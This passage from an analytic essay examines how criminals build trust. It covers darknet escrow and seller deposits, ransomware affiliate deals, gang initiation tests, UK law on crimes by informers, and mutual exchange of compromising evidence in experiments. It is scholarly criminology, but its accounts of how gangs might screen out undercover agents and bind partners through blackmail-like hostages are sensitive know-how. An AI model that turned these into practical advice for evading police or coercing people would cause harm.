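| First player reported 6 | 52.5% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Second player matched a report of 6 | 73.9% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Pairs that matched on 6 | 38.8% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Pairs in which the second player undercut | 31.2% | 38.8% | 37.4% |

Public records made profitable cheating three to four times as common. The second player betrayed the first in almost a third of the public interactions. Knowing a partner's shape made little difference when only his partners saw his reports.

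Public records may have helped partly because a 6 was unusually good evidence. A student who reported 6 had quite possibly lied to the experimenter but had certainly not undercut a partner in that round, because undercutting with a 6 would require the partner to have reported a 7. The villain's paradox makes this combination hard to find. The evidence was still imperfect because the records did not show who had moved first, and the first player had no opportunity to undercut.

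Trusting a partner had a higher expected payoff than many students seem to have thought. A first player who reports 6 earns more on average than one who stays out if the second player matches the 6 more than a third of the time. At the rates in the table, reporting 6 earned about 4.4 units on average with public records and about 2.6 with private ones. Yet only about a quarter of first players in the private versions reported 6. Some of the others were presumably honest, and some may have disliked the risk of getting nothing.

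The chance that a student would undercut a partner rose by 5.6 percentage points for each extra point in the student's average report when rolling alone. Dishonesty when rolling alone did not predict who would enter. Lying to another student in a separate task did not predict undercutting, so undercutting may be linked only to cheating the experimenter.

The comparison between versions is flawed because, by chance, 35.7% of the students in the public version had taken part in more than five earlier experiments, compared with 11.4% and 5% in the others. The public groups were already reporting higher numbers when they rolled alone, and they matched on 6 more often in the first round, before there was any history to see. They may have expected others to see their reports, or just understood the game better. The researchers repeated their regressions without the eight most dishonest public groups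 and got the same results, which makes chance differences a less likely explanation.

Because the researchers controlled who saw what, an experiment like this can show that information changes how people cheat together, but not how often criminals betray one another. The students earned €16.70 on average, risked no arrest, and knew that no police officer was playing. Their records were accurate, and nobody could discard a shape and return as a newcomer. Criminals may be more willing than students to cheat a partner, but some can also punish a partner who cheats, so the result could differ in either direction.

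### Deposits and escrow

Where traders can change names and fake reviews, a market can require sellers to pay a deposit. AlphaBay, a large cryptomarket, took $300 from each seller, who could lose it by cheating. The deposit makes each new name cost money, but it exceeds the seller's gain only when the theft is small. A seller who stole a $1,100 payment would lose the deposit and still be $800 ahead, apart from the damage to his reputation.

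Escrow protects the buyer of a large order better, because the seller gets the money only after the buyer confirms delivery. If they disagree, the market decides. *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) studied whether escrow increased sales on AlphaBay, using data on 466,714 drug transactions by 2,566 sellers between March 2015 and January 2017. About 80% of the listings used escrow, and the rest required payment in advance.

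The researchers compared listings by the same seller posted at about the same time, controlling for the type, quantity and price of the drug. Listings with escrow sold 5.4 fewer items than listings without it, a large difference given that the average listing sold about 15. But escrow increased sales for orders above about $1,100, which fits the idea that a seller's name and deposit are enough security for a small purchase but not for a large one.

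Andrei and colleagues suggest that escrow took the place of trust between traders. Buyers who had paid in advance left warmer comments and more often used words related to trust. But buyers probably pay in advance when they already trust the seller, so their comments would be warmer anyway. A seller may also drop escrow for the products he expects to sell best. The study compares similar listings well, but it cannot rule out either possibility.

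Sellers have reasons to dislike escrow. The cryptocurrency may lose value while the market holds it, a buyer may refuse to release the payment, and the police may seize the whole fund. Sellers with more repeat customers used escrow less, but only by one percentage point for every 305 repeat transactions.

### Vouching online

A forum can also admit only people whom existing members recommend. On Darkode, a hacking forum whose governance Lusthaus (2025) has studied, a member invited a candidate, who then had to present the skills or products he could offer. The procedure therefore tested competence as well as connections. The FBI still infiltrated the forum before the authorities closed it in 2015.

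An online vouch is usually weaker than one given face to face, because the voucher may know only the person's username and can abandon his own. Some cybercriminals solve this by meeting in person. Lusthaus interviewed former cybercriminals for *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?* (2018) and found that offline contact could improve cooperation, even though their work depends on anonymity. Someone who knows a partner's face or home town can find him if he cheats, but can also identify him to the police.

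### When the market itself cheats

Escrow moves the problem of trust from the seller to the market's administrators. In an exit scam, they close the site and keep the money they were holding for other people. Like sellers with a good reputation, administrators will stay honest as long as their future earnings are worth more than what they could steal. For administrators, that means comparing future commissions with the money in escrow, and a threat of arrest reduces the value of those commissions. Abacus, then one of the largest Western drug markets, went offline in July 2025, probably in an exit scam, after users had complained that they could not withdraw their funds. European police had closed a rival market, Archetyp, only weeks earlier.

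The police can also remove the person forum members relied on. In July 2025, they arrested a man in Kyiv suspected of running XSS, a Russian-language hacking forum with more than 50,000 registered users. He had allegedly settled disputes and guaranteed transactions between members. Members who stayed had to ask whether the police now controlled the site and could read their old messages. In January 2026, the FBI seized RAMP, a forum that openly allowed ransomware groups to recruit.

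Ransomware groups like Medusa, the gang Syn claimed to recruit for, lend their software to affiliates in return for a share of the ransom, and each side can cheat the other. In March 2024 an affiliate complained that the group ALPHV had kept all of a ransom of about $22 million, paid after an attack on the American company Change Healthcare. ALPHV then shut down and posted a fake police seizure notice on its site.

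LockBit, for several years the most active of these groups, asked applicants for links to their profiles on criminal forums and a deposit of one bitcoin. The profiles were evidence of competence and past conduct, and the deposit discouraged people who were only curious. In February 2024 British police and their partners took over LockBit's systems and left a message telling affiliates who logged in that the police had their details. The group lost much of its reputation and later opened a cheaper programme to anyone who paid $777, a fee too small to keep police out.

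## What does a test of commitment show?

The police can pay an entry fee like LockBit's $777 for an undercover officer, but they may forbid him to commit a robbery. Some groups therefore require a test of commitment, a crime or a sacrifice they demand of a candidate before trusting him.

As with any signal, the test's value depends on how much an impostor would lose by performing the act. A state agent's loss depends mainly on what he is allowed to do. Suppose again that being believed is worth 100, and that a genuine recruit who commits a robbery loses 40, mostly through the risk of prison. An officer whose force forbids the robbery would lose his career and face prosecution, a loss of perhaps 500, so he refuses. If his force authorises the robbery in advance, he no longer risks prison and may lose only 10, which makes the test easier for him than for a real robber.

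A recruit who only wants excitement has no employer who forbids him to commit the robbery, so the test keeps him out only if he is unwilling to do it, perhaps because he is afraid or does not want to hurt anyone.

Painful ordeals, such as a beating by the other members, can also deter people who are only half interested. They are less useful for screening out state agents, because an officer can legally submit to a beating.

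In The Independent's *Inside the dark world of the gang initiation ceremonies*, a youth worker describes a boy who, to join a gang, had to either eat dog faeces or rob another boy and stab him in the leg. He ate the faeces and ended up in hospital. The gang admitted him, but he had little chance of promotion because he had not shown the older members that he could be ruthless.

### What a completed crime leaves unknown

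A recruit who robs a shop on a gang's orders has shown that he will take a risk and do as he is told. If the robbery was difficult, he has also shown some skill. If undercover officers in that country are not allowed to commit robbery, he is also less likely to be one.

When a recruit robs a shop on a gang's orders, the gang can still misjudge why he obeyed. A boy may do it because he fears the gang, then tell the police everything once he fears the police more. Even a willing recruit has shown his commitment only on that day, and a prosecutor may offer him a shorter sentence years later. The crime also gives the gang evidence against him, which may keep him loyal whatever his character.

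Committing a crime is weaker proof that someone is not an informer, since an informer who is a real criminal can commit another robbery without telling his handler. Baroness O'Loan, a former Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland, told the House of Lords that she had seen informers go far beyond what the authorities had allowed, and that their handlers sometimes knew but cared more about keeping the informer than about dealing with the crime (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A gang that treats a crime as proof therefore relies on the police to control their own informers.

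### How London gangs choose recruits

The sociologist James Densley spent two years doing fieldwork with gang members in London to find out why only some young people get into gangs when many others have similar backgrounds and motives. In *Street Gang Recruitment*, Densley (2012) argues that gangs look for hard-to-fake signs of the qualities they want, because police informants, rival gang members and thrill-seekers may copy the easier ones.

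*'We'll show you gang'* (Densley and Stevens, 2014) describes interviews that appear to come from the same fieldwork. In 2008 and 2009, Densley interviewed 52 self-described members of 12 gangs and 17 of their associates. The interviewees were aged 13 to 34. Like a gang, Densley had to screen for impostors, and his methods were similar to those a gang might use. He counted people as members only if they claimed membership, could answer questions about the gang, and were vouched for by another self-described member.

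Interviewees commonly said that gangs admitted only people with earlier connections to active members, often childhood friends or relatives. One said that as a relative you had "already proved yourself because you're part of that bloodline". Other recruits already had experience of violence. One man was 13 or 14 when his father began taking him along to collect debts and making him and his brother beat up grown men. Like a long prison term, such a history is hard for the police to arrange, so it is better evidence than a single crime committed on a gang's orders.

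Gangs apparently did not treat what people had done to get in as proof of lasting loyalty. Members said they were happy enough to let people leave, because an unwilling member who knew the gang's secrets was a danger to everyone else. But they wanted assurances that anyone who left would not talk to the police.

The interviews cannot show how well the gangs' screening worked. Densley spoke only to people whom gangs had accepted, so he could not count the informers and thrill-seekers they had turned away. He also found his interviewees by referral, starting with professionals whose work focused almost entirely on Black communities, and 93% of the sample was Black. Some interviewees may have exaggerated their violence, as Densley and Stevens acknowledge.

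Formal initiations may also be rarer than people who work with gangs believe. *Going Solo* (Windle and Briggs, 2015) examined drug dealing in one London gang. Its members described a loose network, while seven practitioners tended to describe a hierarchy with formal recruitment. The story of the boy who ended up in hospital also came from a practitioner. It may well be true, but it is weak evidence that such ordeals are common.

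### Signals in survey data

Pyrooz and Densley (2016), in *Selection into Street Gangs*, looked for the same kind of selection in the United States. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which has interviewed the same people repeatedly since they were teenagers. They built a signalling scale from the answers, meant to measure how strongly a young person showed hard-to-fake signs of the qualities gangs want. Their statistical method, a mixed graded response model, estimates one underlying trait from several answers, giving more weight to those that best distinguish people with a lot of the trait from people with little.

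The survey followed people over time, so the researchers could compare the scores with what happened later. Young people with higher scores were more likely to join a gang. When they joined, their offending increased more than that of lower-scoring members, although not in proportion to the score. Both results held after the researchers adjusted for alternative explanations.

We would expect this if gangs choose the recruits who will be most useful to them. But young people with high scores may also have been more eager to join. The survey records who became a member but not who asked to join and was refused, so we cannot easily separate the gang's choice from the recruit's. Pyrooz and Densley call their analysis suggestive.

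The study also did not test whether demanding a crime helps a gang, because the scale describes the recruits rather than the tests gangs set them. Hardly any of the teenagers can have been working for the police, so the results don't show how well signals keep out state agents.

### Tests that favour the reckless

A gang that admits whoever is most willing to hurt a stranger may get recruits it does not want. *What Stringer Bell Can Teach Us about Gangs* (Hoekstra, 2012) summarises Densley's finding that London gangs prized a reputation for effective but "disciplined violence". People fear a gang with such members, so it has to fight less often. Some gangs had "taken out" members known for indiscriminate violence because they were more of a liability than an asset.

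Suppose a gang has 100 candidates, of whom 80 are disciplined and 20 are reckless. It orders each to stab a stranger, and 30% of the disciplined candidates and 90% of the reckless ones do it. The gang admits those who obey, 24 disciplined and 18 reckless, so the reckless share rises from 20% of candidates to 43% of recruits. It also turns away 56 disciplined candidates, some of whom may have refused because they saw that the stabbing was a pointless risk.

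The police now have 42 stabbings to investigate. Any recruit they arrest knows who gave the order and has a reason to inform because he faces a long sentence, so a test meant to keep informers out can create them.

A gang can avoid some of these drawbacks by watching how a candidate behaves over months or years. This takes longer than a test, but it shows his judgement as well as his nerve. That may be why the people Densley interviewed stressed existing connections when they explained who got in.

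### Crimes that British agents may commit

The law that governs state agents affects how much a crime proves about a recruit. In Britain the main law is the *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021*. A covert human intelligence source is someone, either an undercover officer or an informer, who forms or keeps up a relationship to obtain information secretly.

The Act allows police forces, the intelligence agencies and several other public bodies, including the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission, to authorise crimes by their sources. The official who gives permission must believe that the crime is necessary for one of three purposes:

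- protecting national security
- preventing or detecting crime, or preventing disorder
- protecting the country's economic well-being.

The official must also believe that the crime is proportionate to its aim, and must consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve it. An authorised crime is "lawful for all purposes", so the source is immune from prosecution and from civil claims. The Act does not list any crimes that officials may never authorise.

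Britain had set limits before, in a 1986 Home Office circular based on one from 1969 (Scott, 2022, *Authorising Crime*). Police could let an informant take part in a crime that others were planning only if the informant had a minor role, did not actively plan or commit the crime, and was essential to catching the main offenders before they injured anyone or caused serious damage.

The Royal Ulster Constabulary, then Northern Ireland's police force, did not apply these rules, which it called "unrealistic" for a force that needed to keep agents inside paramilitary groups. Brian Nelson, a British army agent, became a senior member of the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group, and later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder. A paramilitary leader who had read the circular and concluded from Nelson's crimes that he could not be an agent would have been wrong.

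Before the 2021 Act, MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, authorised crimes under a policy that was secret for many years. An authorisation gave no immunity, but MI5 could use it to argue that a prosecution was not in the public interest. A tribunal upheld the policy in 2019 by three votes to two, and the government introduced the bill that became the Act while an appeal was pending.

### The checklist argument

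The bill did not list forbidden crimes. The Home Office argued in *Limits of Authorised Conduct* (2020) that a list would give criminals, terrorists and hostile states a checklist for testing suspected sources. The limits would instead come from the Human Rights Act 1998, which protects the right to life and prohibits torture.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded. In *Legislative Scrutiny* (2020), it pointed out that other countries published limits even though their agents faced the same risk.

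| Country | People covered | What the rules exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | People acting under the intelligence service's power to authorise crimes | Causing death or bodily harm, sexual violation, torture or cruel treatment, detaining someone, obstructing justice, and property damage that endangers someone |
| Australia | Officers and civilians in federal controlled operations | Conduct likely to cause death or serious injury, or to involve a sexual offence |
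| United States | FBI informants | Any act of violence except in self-defence |
| United Kingdom | All authorised sources | No listed crimes |

The committee also noted that the bill let a minister issue an order prohibiting the authorisation of particular conduct. The order would be public, so criminals could use it as a checklist too. A gang that knew the law well enough to use a list could presumably also use the Human Rights Act to test people.

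The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2021) reports the government's answer. The government called comparisons with other countries unhelpful, because each has its own legal system and faces different threats, and it mentioned the unique challenges of Northern Ireland. It said that criminals do test suspected sources. A list could also harm people who had nothing to do with the police, because gangs might require new members to commit the listed crimes, and someone falsely suspected of informing might commit one to clear himself.

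The government replied that existing law already contained a similar power to make orders. Ministers had used it to add safeguards for child sources and undercover officers. This explains why the bill included such a power, but not why a public order banning certain crimes would be less useful to criminals than a list in the Act.

The House of Lords tried to add limits to the covert intelligence bill. On 13 January 2021, peers voted on an amendment by Baroness Massey that resembled the Canadian list (text in Church in Parliament's *Votes*, 2021). The Independent reported that the Lords added a ban on the most serious crimes, including murder, torture and rape, but ministers reversed it. Peers voted on the limits again on 9 February (UK Parliament, *Lords considers Commons changes to the covert intelligence bill*, 2021). The bill became law on 1 March without a list, but with a power to prohibit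 conduct by order.

### Would a list help criminals?

Suppose a gang orders 1,000 candidates to commit a serious assault. One hundred of them are state agents, and 80% of the other 900 carry out the assault. The test's value depends on how many of the agents also carry it out.

| Agents who carry out the assault | Agents among those who pass | Agents among those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% |
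| Half | 6.5% | 22% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the top row, everyone who passes is genuine, but so are most people who refuse. In the bottom row, agents behave like everyone else, so the gang learns nothing, which is another case of pooling.

These results depend on what agents do, whether or not the legal limits are public. If agents never commit serious assaults, a test that requires one excludes every agent even when the limits are secret, and gangs may eventually notice that agents always refuse. Keeping the limits secret protects agents only if the state sometimes authorises the crime or gangs wrongly believe it does.

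A list would therefore matter most for crimes whose status is uncertain. The government already said in its reply to the committee that no valid authorisation could violate the right to life or the ban on torture, so criminals would have learned little from a list confined to murder, torture and rape that they could not work out themselves. During the bill's passage, the security minister also told the Commons that sexual relationships between undercover officers and their targets would never be authorised, and public police guidance forbids undercover officers to act as agents provocateurs.

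The checklist argument is stronger against a list as broad as Canada's, which covers bodily harm and detention, or a rule like the FBI's against almost all violence. Suppose a genuine recruit gains 100 from being believed, but loses 40 by carrying out a beating and 300 by committing a murder. If murder is the only crime that agents certainly cannot commit, the gang has no perfect test that genuine recruits would take. If the law also rules out beatings, a beating becomes such a test, provided that agents obey the law.

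The government's concern about people under false suspicion also fits the theory. Committing a crime can clear a suspect only if others believe that no agent could have done it, so a list of crimes agents may not commit would give a falsely suspected person more reason to commit one of them. But if the limits are uncertain, a suspicious gang could demand something worse. A broad list might therefore lead to more initiation crimes, while having no list might lead to fewer but more serious ones.

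Neither the government nor the committee gave figures on how often criminals test people in this way, or evidence on whether published limits had exposed agents in Canada, Australia or the United States. These examples show that a country can run agents under published limits, but not how many agents it loses as a result.

The government made a similar argument against banning officials from authorising children to commit crimes. It said gangs would be more likely to force children into crime if they knew that the state would never permit a child source to offend. But the same document reported only 17 child sources between January 2015 and December 2018. Almost none of the children a gang meets can therefore be sources, so the gang would learn very little by testing them. It might still test them if it thought child sources were common. The Act allows officials to authorise crimes by under-18s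 in exceptional circumstances.

### The cost to victims

The European Convention on Human Rights requires laws that interfere with certain rights to be clear enough for the public to foresee when officials may use their powers. A reader of the 2021 Act cannot tell whether it lets an official authorise an informer to beat someone up. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought it wrong to give officials such an open-ended power and rely on the Human Rights Act to restrain them. The Human Rights Act was already in force during much of the period when undercover police officers deceived women in protest groups into intimate relationships.

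The Home Office had also suggested that the state might not be responsible under the Convention for a crime that would have happened anyway, or one that the authorities intended to disrupt. Campaign groups told the committee that this view would allow officials to authorise an informer to take part in a punishment beating or shooting. The committee answered that a good intention cannot justify violating an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured.

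The murder of Pat Finucane in Northern Ireland shows how serious the harm can be when limits on running agents are missing or ignored. Loyalist paramilitaries killed Finucane, a Belfast lawyer, in 1989. A government-commissioned review by Sir Desmond de Silva found in 2012 that state employees had "actively furthered and facilitated" the murder. De Silva also criticised the government's "wilful and abject failure" to provide adequate rules for running agents.

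Under the 2021 Act, a victim of an authorised assault cannot successfully sue the attacker, and will probably never learn that an official authorised it. The victim can still claim from the state's criminal injuries compensation scheme. Scott warns that the courts may never decide whether the Act complies with the Convention, because in the MI5 case the Court of Appeal held that the claimants had no standing to bring their human rights claim.

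In February 2026 the Lords debated an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti that would have removed the immunity for authorised crimes. Hansard records that O'Loan asked the minister, Lord Hanson, about the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's recent criticism of how authorities recorded authorisations. Hanson cited the commissioner's finding, in an annual report from 2024, that authorisations for police undercover operatives were of a "good standard". He also said that an authorisation does not make lawful any conduct beyond what it permits.

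These inspections check whether officials follow the rules, so they cannot show whether the missing list has protected any agents. But they matter a great deal to victims, because inspectors can read the authorisations that victims cannot.

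## How does shared compromising information make partners trustworthy?

Partners who are not testing each other can still exchange the kind of evidence that a gang gains from a recruit's initiation crime.

Schelling described an extreme case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but the prisoner could then inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise, so both men need a way to make it binding. Schelling's answer is for the prisoner to confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail. If he has never committed such an act, he might commit one in front of the kidnapper.

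The confession helps the prisoner because it makes him vulnerable, much as a company wins orders because its customers can sue it. But if he invents a crime, or confesses to one that nobody could prove, the kidnapper has nothing to use against him. The punishment must also matter more to the prisoner than seeing his kidnapper in jail, so a man who has only confessed to padding his expenses would probably still go to the police.

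### Punishment at the authorities' expense

Gambetta and Przepiorka developed Schelling's idea into a general account of how people who cannot rely on the law make deals. Each partner gives the other compromising information, meaning evidence of a breach that would be punished if disclosed. The evidence serves as a hostage, because anyone who cheats can expect his partner to denounce him.

Denouncing someone may take no more than a phone call. Detectives, prosecutors and prison officers do the rest at public expense, without knowing that they are enforcing a bargain between criminals. As the researcher Paolo Campana points out in the RCMP's *A matter of mistrust*, information about an act is compromising because the state penalizes the act. Others can also impose a penalty, such as an adulterer's spouse.

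Tax evaders and embezzlers can share compromising information without hurting anyone or hiring a mafia that might turn on them. Sharing it can also secure a single deal between strangers. By contrast, the public records that supported joint cheating in the experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues depended on repeated dealings within a group.

Compromising information is also more practical than a human hostage. The Romans took hostages to secure promises, but a criminal would have to house and guard one, and a partner who handed over a cousin might care less about the cousin's safety than his own. Evidence is easy to hide, and the partner who provides it will be punished himself if it is exposed.

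Ordinary blackmailers use the same kind of information, but they usually get it without the victim's consent and leave him worse off. Hardin argued in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993) that there are exceptions, since some targets would rather pay than see a secret published. Such a deal is structured like an ordinary exchange, in which both sides gain if both keep the deal, but each is tempted to take what the other offers and give nothing back. A criminal who volunteers his secrets goes further than these targets, because he makes himself open to blackmail so that others will deal with him.

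### One-sided and mutual exchange

Some criminal and political organisations collect evidence on their recruits and give them none in return. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, reportedly requires new members to reveal a highly embarrassing secret. An organisation with such evidence can cut a recruit's share or give him dangerous work, and he will accept any loss smaller than the harm of exposure if he thinks he would otherwise be exposed. People therefore need a large reward before they agree to hand over evidence against themselves and get none in return.

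Unlike Schelling's prisoner, who had no choice about dealing with his kidnapper, a recruit can often refuse. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) models that choice mathematically. Kompromat is the Russian word for compromising material. In the paper's main example, a secret police chief who favours harsh measures has a reason to report harmless groups as dangerous, and the ruler, who knows this, ignores the reports. If the ruler holds a damaging file on the chief and would release it on suspecting a lie, the chief has a reason to tell the truth and the ruler has a reason to listen, so both can end up better off. Stalin held such material on the heads of his secret police.

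Even if the chief has been honest, the file may leak by accident, or the ruler may release it after wrongly suspecting a lie. If the chief values the job at 20 and avoiding disclosure at 100, the chief should refuse the job once the risk of undeserved disclosure exceeds 20%. In Peru, the secret police chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept videos of politicians and others accepting bribes. The videos leaked, and President Fujimori's government fell.

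Kompromat also harms an organisation when nothing leaks. Once outsiders know that the organisation uses it, they think worse of everyone who works there. Good candidates stay away, and those who join have less reputation left to lose, which weakens the threat of exposure. Hübert and Little conclude that such an organisation must also attract enough people with nothing to hide, presumably because the compromised members then look no different from the rest. The loss of reputation matters less to a street gang, whose members mainly fear prison.

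In a mutual exchange of compromising information, each partner holds evidence against the other. Gambetta and Przepiorka mention examples from corrupt networks and paedophile rings. Noel Biderman, who ran Ashley Madison, a dating site for adulterers, recommended the principle to his customers: "you need someone who's taking the same level of risk as you". Schelling's case is also mutual, because the prisoner already knows about the kidnapping.

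The two partners should have about the same amount to lose from disclosure. Suppose a customs officer would lose the equivalent of 100, in career and freedom, while a smuggler would lose only 5, in a fine. The officer has good reason to keep his word, but the smuggler will cheat for any gain above 5, even if he is certain the officer will denounce him.

### Old breaches and new ones

A partner can confess something he has already done, even if it is unrelated to the deal. A man might admit to tax fraud to reassure the people he plans to import cocaine with. He might also reveal an offence to keep committing it with others, like employees who clock in for one another. But an old offence can lose its value as a hostage, for example when the time limit for prosecuting it runs out.

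Committing a new breach is riskier and may hurt someone outside the deal. But the partner can watch, so he knows it really happened, and even someone with a clean record can commit one.

Partners can also break a rule together, so that both become vulnerable at the same time. Gambetta and Przepiorka cite research by Varese, Wang and Wong on Chinese businessmen who bond by visiting prostitutes together. Each man could then report the other, because prostitution is illegal in China, or tell the other's wife.

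### The venture game

Gambetta and Przepiorka designed a game to test the idea. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to take part in a joint robbery. If either stays out, there is no robbery and each earns €4.50. If both take part, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each player €6.50, or run off with it, which gives the guard €8.50 and costs the other player €1.

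Two players who share earn €2 more each than they would by staying out. But if both intend to run off with the loot, each can expect only

½ × 8.50 + ½ × (−1) = €3.75,

so they should stay out. With a mixture of honest players and cheats, the answer depends on the proportions. If everyone else takes part, a player who intends to share gains by joining in only when more than 47% of the others would share. A player who intends to cheat needs only 20%. A population in which 30% would share therefore attracts cheats and puts off honest players.

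Now suppose that each player holds evidence that would cost the other €4. A guard who runs off still earns €8.50 if the partner keeps quiet, but only €4.50 if the partner denounces him. If v is the chance of denunciation, the guard does better by sharing when

6.50 > 8.50 − 4v,

which means when v is above one half. A penalty of €20 would deter the same guard if the chance of denunciation were anything above 10%.

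### Would a cheated partner carry out the threat?

Denouncing a partner costs €0.50 in the game and doesn't bring back the loot. A player who has already lost €1 to a cheat would be down €1.50 after denouncing him, so a purely selfish player wouldn't denounce him. A guard who expects this will run off with the loot despite the evidence against him.

Gambetta and Przepiorka used software to find 269 equilibria of the game, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only his own. Both players take part in only four of these, where they share the loot and would denounce a partner who cheated. But none of the four is subgame perfect, which means each includes at least one threat that would not be worth carrying out when the time came.

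But people are not purely selfish, and many resent being worse off than someone who cheated them. Denouncing a cheat costs the victim €0.50 and the cheat €4, which narrows the gap between them by €3.50. A victim willing to pay 15 cents for each euro the gap narrows will therefore denounce the cheat. If more than half the players would do so, even selfish guards have a reason to share.

A partner might also denounce someone who kept his word. So in the game, two players who hold evidence against each other can choose yes (denounce), no, or "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both choose the third option, neither pays a penalty. If one chooses it and the other denounces, both pay. A player can therefore commit in advance to retaliating, and pays nothing if the other keeps quiet. Denouncing such a player costs €4.50 instead of €0.50.

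The conditional option is less helpful to someone who has already lost the loot, because the guard who took it can also choose the option. Denouncing that guard would then cost the victim €4.50. So the option makes retaliation for a denunciation credible, but retaliation for theft still depends on how angry the victim is.

### The Bologna experiment

The researchers ran the game with 186 students at the University of Bologna in early 2016, according to Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Replication files* (2023). The students earned €22 on average. They played with a randomly chosen partner in each round, so they could not build a reputation.

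For the first eight rounds, the students played the basic game. The researchers then labelled the 94 who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92, some of whom had mostly stayed out, "doves". The hawk label served as compromising information. In half of the experiment, nobody could impose a penalty. In the other half, a student who took part in a robbery with a known hawk could afterwards make the hawk pay €4, but nobody could penalise a dove.

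Each student then played nine rounds in which the computer showed both players' labels, and nine in which players chose whether to show their own. This produced four conditions. The table shows the regression results from Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement, converted to percentages, for pairs who knew each other's labels.

| Condition | Hawks with hawks: share | Hawks with hawks: cheat | Hawks with hawks: stay out | Doves with doves: share |
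|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shown automatically, no penalty | 23% | 59% | 18% | 63% |
| Labels shown by choice, no penalty | 10% | 77% | 13% | 63% |
| Labels shown automatically, penalty possible | 39% | 34% | 27% | 79% |
| Labels shown by choice, penalty possible | 67% | 17% | 17% | 75% |

Without a penalty, most hawks tried to cheat one another instead of staying out. The researchers had considered whether hawks cooperated simply because they shared a label, and this result rules that out.

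When the computer showed the labels, hawks shared with each other 39% of the time if a penalty was possible and 23% if it wasn't. The penalty may not explain this difference, because sharing between doves was also 16 points higher, although nobody could penalise them. Different students played with and without the penalty, so those who played with it may have been more cooperative from the start. The difference in cheating is more convincing evidence that the penalty had an effect, because cheating was 25 points lower between hawks but only 8 points lower between doves.

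Hawks who chose to reveal themselves when a penalty was possible shared 67% of the time, which was not statistically different from the doves' 75%. But very few pairs of hawks revealed themselves. The percentages and their margins of error fit a total of about a dozen decisions, eight of them to share, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

These hawks had also chosen to reveal the label. A hawk who intends to share has less to fear from a penalty than one who intends to cheat, so revealing the label was partly a signal of good intentions. We can't tell how much of the sharing was due to the threat of a penalty and how much was due to hawks who already planned to share being more willing to accept that threat.

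Hawks revealed themselves 44% of the time without the penalty but only 22% with it, while doves did so about 84% of the time either way. At the lower rate, two hawks who met would both reveal themselves only about one time in twenty. Gambetta and Przepiorka had expected the penalty to make hawks reveal themselves more often, since it made their label useful. They describe most hawks as unsophisticated opportunists who were afraid to show what they were, even though partners assumed that anyone without a visible label was a hawk.

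Hiding may have been more sensible than that. Hawks had to decide whether to reveal their label before they saw their partner's. Of every 100 possible partners, about 50 were doves and 39 were hawks who would keep their own label hidden. All of these could penalise a hawk who had revealed his label, and they risked no penalty in return. Only about 11 would reveal their own label in exchange.

The experiment also shows how people behave when the evidence is one-sided. When the computer showed the labels and a hawk met a dove, hawks stayed out 55% of the time if the dove could penalise them, compared with 7% if not. With this power, doves stayed out 26% of the time instead of 67%, and half of them now shared. But the proportion of doves who tried to cheat the hawk also rose, from 14% to 24%.

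The students could disclose only breaches they had already committed. They could not commit a new one to win a partner's trust, as Schelling's prisoner might, and the worst penalty was €4.

### When the authorities make good enforcers

In the game, players paid the penalty if and only if someone denounced them. Real police may ignore a tip, or discover an offence without one. A cheat therefore has to compare his risk of punishment if he is denounced with his risk if he is not. The table applies this to the guard in the venture game, who gains €2 by cheating and faces a penalty of €4.

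| Chance of punishment if denounced | Chance of punishment otherwise | Chance of denunciation needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Above 50% |
| 90% | 10% | Above 63% |
| 90% | 30% | Above 83% |
| 60% | 0% | Above 83% |
| 90% | 50% | Even certain denunciation is not enough |
| 40% | 0% | Even certain denunciation is not enough |

Criminals who exchange evidence therefore do best under authorities who punish reliably when told of crimes but seldom discover them on their own. In *Why is Italy Disproportionally Corrupt?*, Gambetta (2018) conjectures that Italy's courts fit this description because they are inefficient but independent. That could help explain why Italy appears more corrupt than other countries at its level of development. However, Gambetta also cites a newer index, based on prosecutions in other countries, which suggests that the usual ratings may overstate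 Italy's corruption.

The bond also breaks if somebody else reveals the secret. After hackers published the personal details of Ashley Madison's subscribers, two lovers whose spouses had read the list could no longer threaten each other with exposure. Some formerly authoritarian countries have revealed which politicians collaborated with the old regime, so that nobody could use the secret against them.

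A government could weaken these bonds by punishing fewer offences, but that would defeat the purpose of having the laws. Gambetta and Przepiorka recommend keeping the number of rules in line with the capacity to enforce them. A state with far more rules than it can enforce leaves many breaches undiscovered, and partners could use evidence of any of them as compromising information to bind themselves to each other.

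Shared compromising information also works only if the authorities can reach both partners. A trafficker in Colombia may have little to fear from a tip to the Italian police. State witness Giacomo Lauro testified in 1992 that Colombian traffickers used to send family members to Europe, whose lives guaranteed the traffickers' promises, and that the Calabrian mafia sent hostages to Colombia.

### Who discloses first?

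Two criminals may both want to exchange compromising information and still never begin, because whoever speaks first is exposed, with nothing on the other, until the other reciprocates. The listener may be a state agent, or may keep the evidence and offer none in return. Schelling adds that anyone who proposes a bargain risks looking too eager for it.

His remedy is to divide the bargain into small steps. Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither wants to pay first. If they take turns making small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment. Two embezzlers could do the same by showing each other one false invoice at a time. If each invoice added €0.40 to the penalty in the venture game, ten would bring it to €4, and neither player would ever be more than one invoice ahead. The method doesn't work for a man whose only offence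 is a murder, because he has no smaller secret to share first.

Nobody has to go first if the partners commit an offence together, or if each finds out about the other's by accident.

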